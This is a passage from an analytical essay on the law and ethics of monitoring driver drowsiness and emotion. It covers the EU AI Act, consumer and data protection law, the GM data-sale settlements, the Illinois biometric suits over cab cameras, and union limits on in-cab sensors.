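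It is less clear that the system impairs anyone's decision. Of every six tired people who buy the plan, two would have bought it when rested, so tiredness accounts for the other four purchases. But the seller's lawyer could argue that the driver's long day impaired those decisions and that the system only chose when to make the offer. The Article's wording partly supports this argument, since it refers to distorting behaviour by impairing people's ability to decide. The Commission's advertising example counts against it, because there, too, the system only chooses the moment. If a court accepted the argument, the ban would cover little manipulation by timing, which is a good reason to reject it.

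The condition about significant harm is the hardest to meet. A loss of €50 is annoying, and the European Commission suggests that short-term, reversible effects may not be significant unless they occur frequently. There are two ways to make the loss look larger:

- Repetition. A driver who is tired and gets a new pitch every week would lose €780 a year on average.
- Scale. Among a million drivers, the seller would find 200,000 tired ones, make 60,000 sales and cost the buyers €3 million.

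The European Commission lists cumulative effects and scale as relevant factors, but it also says that the effects on individuals should be material and significant in each case. Repeated harm to the same person therefore helps an authority's case more than harm to many people does, and a seller who took €50 once from each of 60,000 people might escape the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the threshold for the ban is high and partly subjective. It also reported in early 2026 that no authority had announced any action under Article 5, so nobody knows yet how strictly authorities will apply the article.

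### Is tiredness a protected vulnerability?

Article 5(1)(b) concerns exploiting people's vulnerabilities and does not require proof that the system impaired their ability to decide. But it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", which excludes momentary tiredness.

The European Commission reads the list narrowly. The social or economic situation may be temporary, such as unemployment, but it must be a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group. Situations that anyone may experience, such as loneliness, do not count, so tiredness would not count either. The Commission adds that exploiting loneliness may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). If the same applies to tiredness, the case of the tired driver would again face the difficulty over significant harm.

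The Commission states, in one of its examples, that systems which detect drowsiness in drivers and alert them to rest are beneficial and do not exploit vulnerabilities under Article 5(1)(b). This would not need saying if tiredness could never be a relevant vulnerability, so a lawyer could use it as a hint that tiredness might count. However, the explicit passage on loneliness is stronger evidence to the contrary.

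The law protects some tired people for other reasons. A seller who targets 15-year-olds at two in the morning is exploiting their age. A driver whose sleepiness comes from a long-term disorder such as narcolepsy may be vulnerable because of a disability. A driver who is tired from working two jobs is harder to include, although the tiredness has an economic cause. The Commission would ask whether the driver belongs to a specific disadvantaged group, and many people with two jobs do not. The law could therefore treat equally tired buyers of the same plan differently.

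### Consumer law as a fallback

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC) covers business practices towards consumers, whether or not they involve AI. The European Commission notes that consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, so harm of €50 is enough. An authority also doesn't need to prove that the practice changed anyone's decision, only that it was likely to lead an average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

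Several parts of the Directive could apply to the seller. Under Article 9, authorities deciding whether a practice is aggressive must consider, among other things, whether the trader knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgement". The camera makes the knowledge easy to prove, since a seller who pays for a list of tired people can't claim not to have known they were tired. Gravity would be harder to prove, because the clause was probably written with bereavement in mind more than a long shift, though a driver on the verge of falling asleep might qualify.

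A better route is the Directive's general ban on practices that fall short of professional diligence and materially distort consumers' behaviour. The test is the average consumer, whom the law assumes to be reasonably well informed and observant, and the seller would argue that such a person reads the terms even at midnight. In the 2024 *Compass Banca* case, however, the EU's Court of Justice held that constraints such as cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's judgement. If a practice targets a clearly identifiable vulnerable group, authorities judge it by the average member of that group. The Directive mentions infirmity, age and credulity, but the Commission's 2021 guidance also includes vulnerability that depends on context. It gives the example of a trader who discovers that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and times emotional advertisements accordingly, which closely resembles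 the allegations against Facebook.

Consumer law therefore covers the tired buyer better than the AI Act does. EU law also gives buyers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, so the driver can reconsider after some sleep. If refunds cost the seller nothing extra, the plan would stop being profitable once about 47% of the tired buyers cancelled. Many people never get round to cancelling, though, and the right doesn't cover bets or fast food.

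A person may also have a claim under the GDPR, whose fairness principle forbids using personal data in ways that are unjustifiably detrimental, unexpected or misleading to them, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. Selling an estimate of someone's tiredness to a stranger who profits from it seems to be all three.

All these rules are hard to enforce because the buyer sees an ordinary advertisement and has no reason to complain. An authority would need the seller's targeting records, and would have to suspect something before asking for them. Consumer law also protects only consumers. If a delivery platform offered a courier its worst-paid late run when the courier was too tired to compare it with others, the Directive would not apply, because the courier would be selling work rather than buying a product.

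## Who may receive the result, and for what purpose?

Consumer law can punish a seller who exploits tired drivers, but only after an authority has discovered the scheme. Controlling who receives the estimate would stop the seller earlier. Suppose the van's camera estimates at 3:40 a.m. that the driver is drowsy. Five parties could use that estimate:

| Recipient | What the recipient can do | Who gains | How long the estimate is useful |
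|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Stop and rest | The driver and other road users | Minutes |
| Employer | Call the driver, change the run, or discipline the driver | Both sides from a call, mainly the employer from discipline | Minutes for a call, months for discipline |
| Insurer | Change the premium or contest a claim | The insurer, and drivers whom it rates as safe | Years |
| Police or court | Prosecute, or decide who pays for a crash | Crash victims and the public | Years |
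| Advertiser | Time an offer | The advertiser | Minutes |

Drivers have no reason to use an estimate of their own state against themselves. But they sometimes ignore warnings, which also puts people in oncoming cars at risk. That is the best reason for telling the employer, whose dispatcher can order a stop.

Insurers can also make a safety argument, since a driver who pays more for driving drowsy has a reason to sleep more. But that driver also has a reason to hide drowsiness from the camera, and insurers gain from accurate pricing whether or not anyone drives more safely. Courts have a better claim to the result, because the family of someone killed in a crash has good reason to want to know whether the driver ignored three warnings, even though the answer could send the driver to prison.

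An estimate of a driver's drowsiness can help prevent a crash for only a few minutes, whereas insurers and courts want it much later. Deleting the estimate quickly therefore keeps it from insurers and courts without a rule that names them. Advertisers could still get it, because they want it immediately.

### Does the new purpose fit the old one?

The GDPR's main rule on secondary use is purpose limitation. Under Article 5(1)(b), an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process them further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. A new purpose can be compatible without being identical. Article 6(4) tells the organisation to consider, among other things:

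- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, especially the organisation's relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, such as whether they concern health
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption.

If the van's owner collected drowsiness alerts for safety, using them to fix a bad late run would very probably be compatible. Using them to cut a driver's shifts is much harder to defend, because the driver understood the alarm as protection and loses income. Selling them to an insurer is somewhat linked to the original purpose, since both concern crash risk, but fails on the relationship and the consequences. The advertiser's purpose fails on almost every point.

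Police access is different, because Article 6(4) lets EU or national law authorise using data for an incompatible purpose, such as investigating crime. An employer who holds the data may have to hand them over.

The rule's main weakness is that the organisation collecting the data also states its purpose. An employer could announce on the first day that the camera is for "road safety and performance management", which would make discipline an original purpose. The employer would still have to show that the monitoring was necessary and proportionate, but the driver would lose the simplest objection, that the data was being used for a new purpose.

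### Does the flow fit its setting?

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum (2004) proposes a test that does not depend on the organisation's own wording. She argues that information should be gathered and shared in ways that are appropriate to its context and follow that context's norms. Patients tell doctors about their illnesses, for example, but a doctor who passes the same facts to a patient's employer breaks a norm of medicine.

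The theory describes a flow of information by five features: the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition under which it is shared, such as confidence, legal compulsion or sale. Changing one feature can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. A dispatcher who receives an alert in order to get the driver off the road is much like one who gets a phone call from a worried colleague. A court that orders a company to hand over records after a fatal crash also follows a familiar practice. Drivers expect insurers to know about their accidents, but not to buy records of their eyelid movements. No familiar practice lets an advertiser learn that a driver is struggling to stay awake.

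Interviews modestly support the idea that the recipient matters. Li, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Privacy Perceptions in Sensor-Powered Smart Vehicle Cabins*, spoke to 18 car users about cabin sensors. People using a car they did not own considered whether they trusted parties outside the car, such as the owner, as well as what data the car collected. The van's driver also uses a vehicle that someone else owns, and does so every day. But the participants were all between 22 and 34, and nobody asked them to judge a drowsiness alert sent to a boss.

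Contextual integrity deals with the employer's broad statement of purpose better than the GDPR does, because an employer can't create a norm just by giving notice. It is worse at dealing with new practices such as cab cameras, for which norms are still forming. If enough haulage firms discipline drivers on camera evidence, the practice will become normal whether or not it is fair. Under Nissenbaum's fuller theory, an information flow is also judged by whether it serves the aims of its setting. For the van, this depends on whether discipline makes the roads safer, and the evidence on that is mixed.

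*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* describes contextual integrity as perhaps the dominant privacy theory among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science, but American state privacy law still relies mostly on notice and choice.

The theory is also hard to apply to raw data. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, observes that bare GPS coordinates seem to have no meaning, so privacy norms don't cover them. The same could be true of eyelid measurements. People have norms about who may know that a driver has a sleep disorder, but hardly any about who may have the measurements from which someone could work it out.

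### How driving data reached insurers

The best-documented case of safety data reaching insurers involves Smart Driver, a feature that General Motors launched in 2015 and presented as a way to drive more safely. It recorded hard braking, speeding, seat belt use and late-night driving, among other things, but used no camera and did not estimate drowsiness. *GM to pay $220m to settle claims it sold Smart Driver data* (Constantin, 2026) describes a complaint by the state of Oregon against GM and its connected-car unit, OnStar.

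That year, according to the complaint, GM began selling the data to Verisk, a data broker, and in 2019 it made a similar deal with LexisNexis Risk Solutions. The brokers turned the records into driver ratings, which some insurers used to set prices. GM had told drivers who joined an insurance discount programme that it would share only anonymous data. The states allege that it sold identifiable data on everyone enrolled in Smart Driver. GM also collected precise locations every three seconds and licensed them to another company.

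In October 2026 GM agreed to pay $220 million to 35 states and the District of Columbia to settle driver privacy claims, without admitting wrongdoing. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* puts the number of drivers at nearly 10.3 million. GM made a little over $20 million from selling the drivers' data, or about $2 per driver if both figures cover the same people. Some of those drivers paid higher insurance premiums as a result, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (2026).

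The main federal action came from the Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, which enforces American consumer protection law. It announced its complaint in January 2025 and made its order final a year later. Letters from the FTC (2026) to people who had commented on the draft set out the terms:

- For five years GM may not share location or driving data with consumer reporting agencies, the firms that compile reports on individuals. After that, it needs the driver's express consent.
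- For the 20-year life of the order, GM needs express consent to collect, use or share such data, with exceptions such as helping emergency services.
- GM must delete data that it collected without that consent, and ask third parties that received such data to delete it too.
- GM must set a retention schedule and publish the names of third parties that collect or receive the data.
- Drivers can get a copy of their data, ask for its deletion and opt out of most collection.

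Two insurance and data industry groups asked the FTC to drop the five-year ban, arguing that it would harm consumers, limit competition in insurance based on driving behaviour and burden smaller insurers. The FTC replied that drivers could still send their data directly to their own insurer through an app or a device in the car. In Nissenbaum's terms, the recipient and the information stay the same, but the driver becomes the sender, and the condition for sharing changes from a secret sale to the driver's choice. This is an improvement, but it helps only if drivers can afford to refuse.

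California's case against GM centered on the purpose for which the company used drivers' data. GM kept driving and location data long after it needed them to run OnStar and then sold them, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026). The $12.75 million settlement in May 2026 was the state's first enforcement of the principle that companies should collect and keep only the data they need. DLA Piper's *California's GM Settlement* (2026) compares the state's theory to Article 5 of the GDPR. Texas also had a case pending against GM at the time, according to The Drive's *Shady Selling of Driver Data Just Cost GM Another $12.75 Million*.

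California law bars insurers from using driving data to set rates, and the investigation found that the sales had not raised Californians' premiums. This limit on the recipient thus protected drivers' money even after GM had broken its promises, but not their privacy, because the brokers still had their names and movements.

GM sold driving and location data even though its privacy policy had said it did not, and its internal compliance programme required it to tell customers who might receive their information. The settlements add stronger promises and more supervision. The states' deal requires regular internal and external assessments of GM's privacy programme, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors*. But the data still leave the car, and protection still depends on what the company does with them afterwards.

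### Cab footage as evidence

Secondary use is less clear-cut with fleet cameras, because the manager responsible for safety often also disciplines drivers. In 2021, drivers of Amazon delivery vans told the news site Motherboard that their Netradyne cameras recorded events when other cars cut in front of them, and that these events lowered the scores that determined their bonuses. A driver who did nothing wrong could lose money because of a system that the company had presented as a safety measure.

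Footage also ends up in lawsuits. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant records from the other, and a company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve them. A clip can clear a driver whom another motorist falsely blames, which is one reason fleets buy cameras. It can also show that a firm knew about a dangerous driver and did nothing. Federal investigators also examined Greyhound's camera records after the Illinois crash.

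The company chooses what to record but doesn't fully control who later sees it. An employer may sincerely promise never to use drowsiness clips against drivers, but it cannot guarantee that a court won't use them that way.

### What a gaze recording can reveal

A driver-monitoring camera that takes 60 images a second produces about 1.7 million in an eight-hour shift. The safety function turns them into a few warnings. Someone who obtains the images, or a detailed record of the driver's gaze, can search them for information unrelated to drowsiness.

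Researchers have linked eye movements to health, body mass index, sexual preference and mental effort, according to *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025). Many of these links depend on what the person is looking at, so a gaze record reveals more when combined with the view through the windscreen, and fleet cameras often film both the road and the cab. The links also come mostly from controlled studies of groups. A broker who bought the van's gaze log could not reliably infer the driver's body mass index from it, but an insurer or advertiser can profit from a correlation without certainty.

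Identity is the best-studied inference. In *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR*, Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev (2024) used gaze recordings from 9,202 people wearing virtual reality headsets. Their best system needed 20 seconds of a person following a jumping dot. When set to accept a wrong person once in 50,000 attempts, it rejected the right person 2.4% of the time. At the same setting, a version that used only one eye and a simpler measurement rejected the right person 99.2% of the time. A dashboard camera sees the eyes from further away than a headset does, so it would probably do worse than the best result.

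Picking one person out of a group is harder than confirming a claimed identity, and it gets harder as the group grows. Lohr and colleagues estimated that their system would do no better than guessing once the group reached about 148,000 people. A delivery firm has far fewer drivers, so removing the names from its gaze log would be weak protection.

The identity risk also extends beyond the firm. *Assessing the Privacy Risk of Cross-Platform Identity Linkage using Eye Movement Biometrics* (2024) gives the example of an attacker who matches a person's eye movements on a laptop to those in a car, and then uses the car's GPS to follow that person.

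*Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction* (2021) suggests hiding the driver's identity by extracting only the eye and mouth regions of the image. An audit by Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026), *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, casts doubt on this. They took close-up eye images of 36 people and trained software to identify each person from the data at each stage of a gaze-tracking system, a task in which guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

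| What the attacker sees | People identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Images of the eye | 97.7% |
| The image reduced to eight numbers | 93.2% |
| Exact gaze direction | 72.6% |
| Gaze direction rounded to one of 128 zones | 38.1% |

Even the rounded direction identified people about 14 times as often as guessing. The results overstate the danger in some ways, because the training and test images came from the same recording session. Six numbers describing the eye's position in the image and its brightness identified people 95.5% of the time, so much of the software's success may reflect how each person wore the headset that day. But a dashboard camera could pick up similar clues, such as a driver's height and usual seat position. The audit did not test a plain warning, which carries far less information than anything it did test.

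### Limits that engineers can build in

The EU's data clause for drowsiness and distraction warnings requires a closed loop and immediate deletion. Engineers can turn that idea into specific limits, and an outside auditor could check each one:

| Limit | What it prevents | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Processing on the device | Copies of images on a company's servers | Everything the device transmits during a staged drive and for some days after it |
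| Short memory | Later requests from managers, insurers and courts | The device's storage after a staged drowsy spell |
| A warning as the only output | Scores and rankings of drivers | The messages the device sends to the rest of the vehicle |
| No identity | Matching the result to a person | Whether software can recognise drivers from the device's output |
| No network link | Live sales to advertisers, and remote changes | The hardware, for a radio or a connection to one |

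None of this requires expensive equipment. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025) describes software that recognises 17 kinds of driver behaviour on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobbyist computer, at about 16 images a second. To calculate PERCLOS over one minute at 30 images a second, a device needs to store only whether the eyes were closed in each of 1,800 images, which takes 225 bytes. It can discard each image as soon as it has recorded whether the eyes were closed.

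The limits work only in combination. Suppliers often advertise processing on the device, but a camera can calculate a mood score inside the cab and then send it to the manager. Storing data only briefly does not stop an advertiser who receives the estimate within a second. Leaving out the driver's name achieves little if the employer can find it in the rota.

A device with no network link cannot prompt phone calls like those that seemed to reduce drowsy spells at the Australian freight company. A reasonable compromise for the van would be one outgoing message asking the dispatcher to call now, without video or a score. The dispatcher's system could delete the message at the end of the shift. The employer would lose the history but keep the phone calls, which have the best evidence behind them.

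Software updates are a harder problem because they can change how a device behaves after it passes an audit. An auditor could publish a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and inspectors could check it against the software on vehicles in use. Each new version would need a new check, at least of the parts that store or send data. Encrypted transmissions are also hard to inspect from outside, so the auditor would need the manufacturer's cooperation or a legal right to demand it.

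Vimalkanth and Mitra stress that their attacks show how much an attacker can recover, and that a stronger attacker might recover more. So if an auditor running the identity check fails to recognise any drivers, that does not prove that nobody could.

### What is lost by deleting the data

Manufacturers and investigators can object that deleting data also reduces safety. If a device keeps nothing, nobody can check whether it warned the right drivers, find out what happened before a crash, or use its mistakes to improve it. The objection has some force, since false alarms affect some people more than others, and small tests can miss this.

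Auditors can measure accuracy without recording everyone by testing the device on volunteers whose sleepiness they also measure in other ways. Such tests might still miss people like the man in Zhejiang whose borrowed car kept telling him to pay attention. Devices could also keep anonymous totals, such as warnings per 100 hours of driving, which a garage could read at a service. The manufacturer could learn from unusually high totals that something was wrong, though not why. For the EU's compulsory systems, even these totals might conflict with the data clause, in which case lawmakers would have to permit them.

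Crash investigators have a stronger case because they cannot repeat the crash. A device could keep a rolling 30-second record of warnings and save it only if the airbags go off. Investigators would learn whether the device warned the driver just before the impact, but not whether it had also done so an hour earlier, which could matter a great deal to a victim's family. Keeping the warnings from the whole trip would answer that question, but would create a record of every driver on every journey for the sake of the few who crash. A better compromise would be to record the whole trip and delete the record at the end if there was no crash. The law would also have to say who may read it, since insurers will ask for it.

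Developers can improve their software with recordings from paid volunteers, and they can deliberately recruit people whom cameras often misread. This costs more than collecting data from customers, and it will probably miss some rare situations. The GDPR already leaves some room for research, since Article 5(1)(b) does not treat scientific or statistical use as incompatible with the original purpose if the organisation applies proper safeguards. This would help a university that studies late runs more than a supplier that wants to keep every driver's face "for product improvement", a purpose so broad that it could justify storing almost anything.

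## Can consent or an off switch draw the line?

Limits on storing data and on who receives it apply whether or not the van's driver agrees with them. A simpler rule would let an employer monitor only the drivers who consent. Lawmakers would not have to decide whether boredom is an emotion or how accurate a camera must be, because drivers could weigh such things for themselves. The rule would also allow for differences between drivers, since one may be glad of a camera after a near miss and another may hate spending ten hours a day in front of one.

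The rule works only if drivers know what they are agreeing to and can say no. Illinois law deals well with the first condition but badly with the second.

### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before a private company collects any of these, it must:

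- tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data
- state in writing the specific purpose and how long it will keep and use the data
- obtain a written release.

The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data no later than three years after its last contact with the person. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one without proving a financial loss.

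At work, the release may be one that an employee signs "as a condition of employment", so a haulage firm may tell a driver to sign or find another job. The driver learns what the camera does, which has some value, but cannot refuse the camera and keep the job.

The Illinois law is best known for requiring consent, but it bans companies from selling, leasing, trading or otherwise profiting from someone's biometric data, even if that person agrees in writing. This ban is probably the strongest protection the van's driver would get there. However, it covers face scans and information used to identify a person, so a company might still be able to sell a bare estimate that the driver is tired.

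### The suits over cab cameras

Truck driver Joshua Lewis sued his employer, Maverick Transportation, and the camera supplier Lytx in November 2021, alleging that the camera scanned the geometry of his face to work out what he was doing. Lytx argued that he had to allege that it used the data to identify him. Rosenstengel (2023) rejected this argument in *Memorandum and Order* and let the case go on. In a similar suit against HMD Trucking, another federal judge, Manish Shah, held that a scan only has to be capable of identifying someone, according to Land Line's *Judge won’t toss truckers’ lawsuit over driver-facing cameras* (2025).

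On these readings, a firm may need a release for a distraction camera that never matches a face to a name. Lytx denies that the cameras scan face geometry, and neither judge decided whether they do.

HMD also argued that drivers who refused consent could block safety monitoring, and that federal law on truckers' prices, routes and services overrides the Illinois law. Shah found too little evidence for this and noted that the Illinois law does not require firms to remove cameras. Judges rejected similar arguments at the same early stage in suits against the camera maker Samsara (Mondaq, *Class Action BIPA Lawsuit Against Manufacturer of Dashcam Technology Moves Forward*) and Gemini Motor Transport (Bloomberg Law, *Gemini Motor Trucker Advances Suit Over Driver-Monitoring System*, 2025). These rulings seem right, because the firms could have asked drivers for consent.

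Some drivers have won less. In 2022 an Illinois state judge dismissed a suit against Samsara over cameras at Beelman Truck, the National Law Review reported. Two Ryder drivers dropped their class action in 2025 after settling individually, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ryder Drivers Agree to Settle Truck Camera Biometric Data Suit* (2025), which left other drivers free to sue.

Several companies have paid settlements. The figures below come from FreightWaves' *Each driver's payout in Lytx Illinois biometrics case*, Mealey's *Driver AI Surveillance Data Collection Class Suit Settled With Lytx For $4.25M* (2025), the *Settlement and Release Agreement* between Samsara and the driver David Karling, and Claim Depot's *Lily Transportation Driver-Facing Camera Settlement*.

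| Company | Role | Settlement | Per driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lytx | Camera supplier | $4.25 million | About $631 in Illinois, $845 elsewhere |
| Samsara | Camera supplier | $3.95 million | Depends on the number of claims |
| Lily Transportation | Employer | $132,300 | About $463 |
| Maverick | Employer | $56,800 | $800 before any costs |

Lytx and Samsara both denied breaking the law. Only 3,599 of roughly 85,000 potential class members claimed a share of the Lytx settlement, and the drivers' lawyers received about $1.42 million of it.

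Karling's suit began over Camera ID, a feature that recognises drivers' faces to assign them to trips. He added claims about distraction detection in 2023 and dropped them in 2024, yet the settlement releases Samsara from claims about any data from its dashboard cameras. So drivers gave up their claims about distraction detection without a ruling on whether it breaks the law. Samsara agreed to publish its commitment on face recognition, remind Illinois customers of their duties and give new ones a sample consent form. The suits have led to better paperwork and a few hundred dollars each for some drivers, but companies can keep using the cameras.

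### What the 2024 amendment changed

In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that each scan was a separate violation of the law. The defendant, the hamburger chain White Castle, had estimated that this could cost it $17 billion. In August 2024 legislators limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection of the same data by the same method, and set a similar limit for repeated disclosure to the same recipient. They also confirmed that an electronic signature counts as a release.

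In *Clay v. Union Pacific*, a man who alleged about 1,500 fingerprint scans could have sought $7.5 million under the old rule, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. He can now recover at most $5,000, unless his actual losses were larger. The federal appeals court held in April 2026 that this limit also applies to cases already pending when the amendment took effect, as Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains. The Illinois Supreme Court could still disagree.

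The old rule made no sense for cab cameras. If a court had treated each of the 1.7 million images from an eight-hour shift as a scan, one driver's shift would have led to $1.7 billion in damages. Under the new rule, a firm with 300 drivers risks $300,000 for negligent collection and $1.5 million for reckless collection. That is still enough to persuade a haulage firm to hand out a consent form, but it gives the firm little reason to monitor less, because the form costs almost nothing and drivers who want to keep their jobs will sign it.

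### Why European regulators distrust an employee's yes

Under the GDPR, that signature would usually not count as valid consent. The European Data Protection Board (2020), in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679*, explains that consent is invalid if people have no real choice, feel compelled to agree or will suffer for refusing. Employees depend on their employer, so they are unlikely to refuse without fearing the consequences. The Board gives the example of a request to switch on cameras in a workplace. An employer can rely on consent only in exceptional cases where refusal has no adverse consequences. For instance, a film crew may record in an office if staff who object get equivalent desks elsewhere during filming.

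The van's owner could copy this by offering two vans with the same pay and routes, one with a fatigue camera and one with only the built-in warning. But if eight of ten drivers chose the camera, the manager would start to wonder about the other two. Drivers who sleep well have the least to lose by accepting, so each acceptance makes a refusal look more like an admission of sleeping badly. A written promise of equal treatment would not remove the pressure to accept.

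An employer in Europe therefore usually needs another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest, and has to show that the monitoring is necessary and as unintrusive as possible. The Article 29 Working Party, the Board's predecessor, applied this test to cab cameras in a 2017 opinion. A transport company had fitted cameras that saved video of drivers whenever they braked or swerved suddenly, to improve their driving. The Working Party concluded that the drivers' rights outweighed the company's interest, partly because other equipment, such as lane departure warnings, could prevent accidents. An employer would have a better case for a fatigue camera that kept no video, since its purpose is narrower and more urgent.

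The Working Party was stricter about wearables that track health. It thought employees were highly unlikely to be able to give valid consent to an employer's use of this data, and that the use would be unlawful even if the employer received only workforce totals. Employers may give staff fitness trackers, but only the wearer should see the results.

An Illinois firm cannot lawfully scan a driver's face without the driver's signature. Drivers in Europe have a right to object to monitoring, but an employer with a good enough justification may be able to override it. I still expect most drivers to be better off in Europe, because the employer has to justify the monitoring itself and cannot rely on a signed form.

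### Bargaining as a group

A driver who cannot refuse monitoring alone may be able to refuse it together with colleagues. Article 88 of the GDPR lets EU countries protect employees through laws or collective agreements, including on workplace monitoring. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the elected works council before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation panel decides if they can't agree. A council can ask for terms that no single driver could get, such as deleting the data at the end of each shift. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2024 that such agreements must still meet the GDPR's basic requirements, so a council cannot waive employees' rights under the regulation.

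American unions bargain over the same matters without that legal minimum. The best-known example is the 2023–2028 contract between the delivery company UPS and the Teamsters union. According to the summary by the Teamsters (2023), UPS must prove to the union that driver-facing cameras are disabled, may use driver-facing sensors only to train new drivers, and may not discipline anyone based solely on technology. Because of the word "solely", a manager with one other piece of evidence might still use the data. In Solomon's *UPS must negotiate with Teamsters before introducing new technologies*, the union's president, Sean O'Brien, described the rule more broadly, as a ban on using data from any technology for discipline.

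UPS has reportedly not always kept to the contract. Teamsters for Democratic Union's *Outward Cameras and In-Cab Sensors*, from a reform group within the union, reports that some managers have called drivers into the office over sensor readings, and urges members to file grievances. The World Socialist Web Site's *UPS using AI surveillance cameras from Lytx to monitor drivers* (2025) alleges that UPS has used AI cameras on drivers all along. The site is hostile to the union's leadership, so its claim needs better support than it offers, but the reform group's reports are consistent with it. UPS drivers still have a written rule and a grievance procedure, which most truckers in small firms lack.

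The UPS terms may also reduce safety somewhat. Coaching produced the improvement in the study by Bell and colleagues, and the contract rules out coaching experienced drivers with sensor data. UPS drivers may reasonably accept that trade for themselves, but other people on the road had no say in it.

### The switch in the car

EU car rules give drivers a choice they can change on every trip. The European Commission allows manufacturers to let drivers silence drowsiness warnings, but drivers may not manually turn off the system. Manufacturers must provide a switch for the distraction system, and they can choose whether it turns off the warnings, the whole system, or either one at the driver's choice. Both systems return to normal the next time the driver starts the car, although manufacturers may also require another condition, such as the driver's door having opened, before drowsiness warnings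 resume.

A driver who silences the drowsiness warning may indirectly switch off the monitoring too. The same annex requires the system to deactivate itself in situations that the manufacturer defines, and gives the driver's silencing of the warnings as an example. Little is lost by this, because monitoring a driver without alerting anyone does not make the driver safer.

If the warnings existed only for the driver's own good, a permanent off switch would be hard to argue against, at least for adults, but if they existed only to protect other road users, there should be no switch at all. The rules compromise by letting a driver bothered by false alarms turn the warnings off for one trip but not permanently, so that a decision made in a bad mood doesn't still apply on a night drive months later.

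The compromise is weakest when the driver is drowsy, because the drowsiness rule doesn't stop a driver from silencing the chime just after it sounds and driving on. That leaves a tired person to judge whether tiredness is a problem. The Commission is much stricter with the volunteers who test these systems on real roads. If a volunteer becomes too drowsy to control the car safely, the backup driver must take over, and the volunteer may not drive again in the test.

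Muting the distraction warning also does not necessarily turn off the camera, which may still serve a face login or another feature. Someone who mutes the warning to stop the noise may believe they have also gained privacy.

### Danger to other people

It seems permissible for a car to detect drowsiness without the driver's consent, because passengers, cyclists and drivers in oncoming cars never agreed to share the road with someone who is falling asleep. According to the European Commission, driver fatigue is a factor in 10% to 25% of road crashes in the EU. John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrain people against their will only to prevent harm to others, and drowsy driving clearly causes such harm. This argument is good, but it justifies only measures that reduce the danger, and only as much intrusion as that takes.

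A warning to the driver is easy to justify because it takes only a second or two of an alert driver's time and reaches the one person who can act immediately. If the driver ignores it, a message to a dispatcher can also be justified, because the danger to others continues.

A forced stop is harder to justify. Most warnings in the earlier motorway example went to alert drivers, and stopping every driver who received one would create new dangers on the hard shoulder. The case for a forced stop is much stronger if the driver's eyes have been shut for several seconds and the driver has not responded to an alarm. A car that then slows down, switches on its hazard lights and stops would protect everyone, including the driver.

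The argument starts to fail when the employer stores the data. By the end of the shift the danger has passed, and a record of it protects nobody on that road. An employer could reply that repeated drowsy spells predict the next one, as they might have with the Greyhound driver who had sleep apnoea. That has some merit, but it supports getting the driver to a doctor. The driver could hold the record and show it to the doctor, and the manager would need to know only whether the driver is fit to drive.

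Safety does not justify selling an estimate of a driver's drowsiness. Selling it to an insurer does not wake the driver, and an advertisement that lights up a tired driver's phone makes a crash more likely.

The argument also depends on the job. An employer cannot cite danger to justify tracking an accountant's eyelids, because a tired accountant mostly makes spreadsheet errors, whereas a tired lorry driver can kill strangers. In Europe, the employer can rarely rely on the accountant's consent either.

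Angry drivers can endanger others, mainly through how they drive. A car can measure the gap to the vehicle ahead and warn a driver who follows too closely, whatever the reason. Inferring mood is the most tempting extension of driver monitoring, but cameras detect anger poorly, and trying to detect it can expose a driver's opinions and private troubles.

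## Which tests separate protection from exploitation, and how do they decide hard cases?

Danger to other people can justify a drowsiness alarm that the driver never agreed to, so sellers of monitoring software have a reason to call their products safety measures. Regulators, researchers, engineers and unions have proposed conditions for monitoring people's states. Most of them were thinking of emotions, but their conditions also apply well to fatigue.

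### What others have proposed

The closest thing to an official list of tests is the set of conditions the European Commission attaches to the AI Act's safety exception, such as strict necessity and a danger to life or health. In a footnote, the Commission adds that EU employment law also requires employers to consult workers or their representatives before introducing such technology. An employer cannot use the AI Act to justify skipping this step.

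Some of the people who build emotion recognition have written stricter rules for themselves. *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications* (Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues, 2021), by a team mostly from Microsoft, sets out 12 guidelines. People should be able to refuse measurement without losing important opportunities, delete what a system has recorded about them and complain through a channel that names someone accountable. By default, only the person measured should see the results. The paper also suggests that a car should report "closed eyes" rather than "drowsiness", since that is what the camera detects. That label is more accurate, but it gives a van driver little protection, because a manager who sees 14 episodes of closed eyes can still infer drowsiness.

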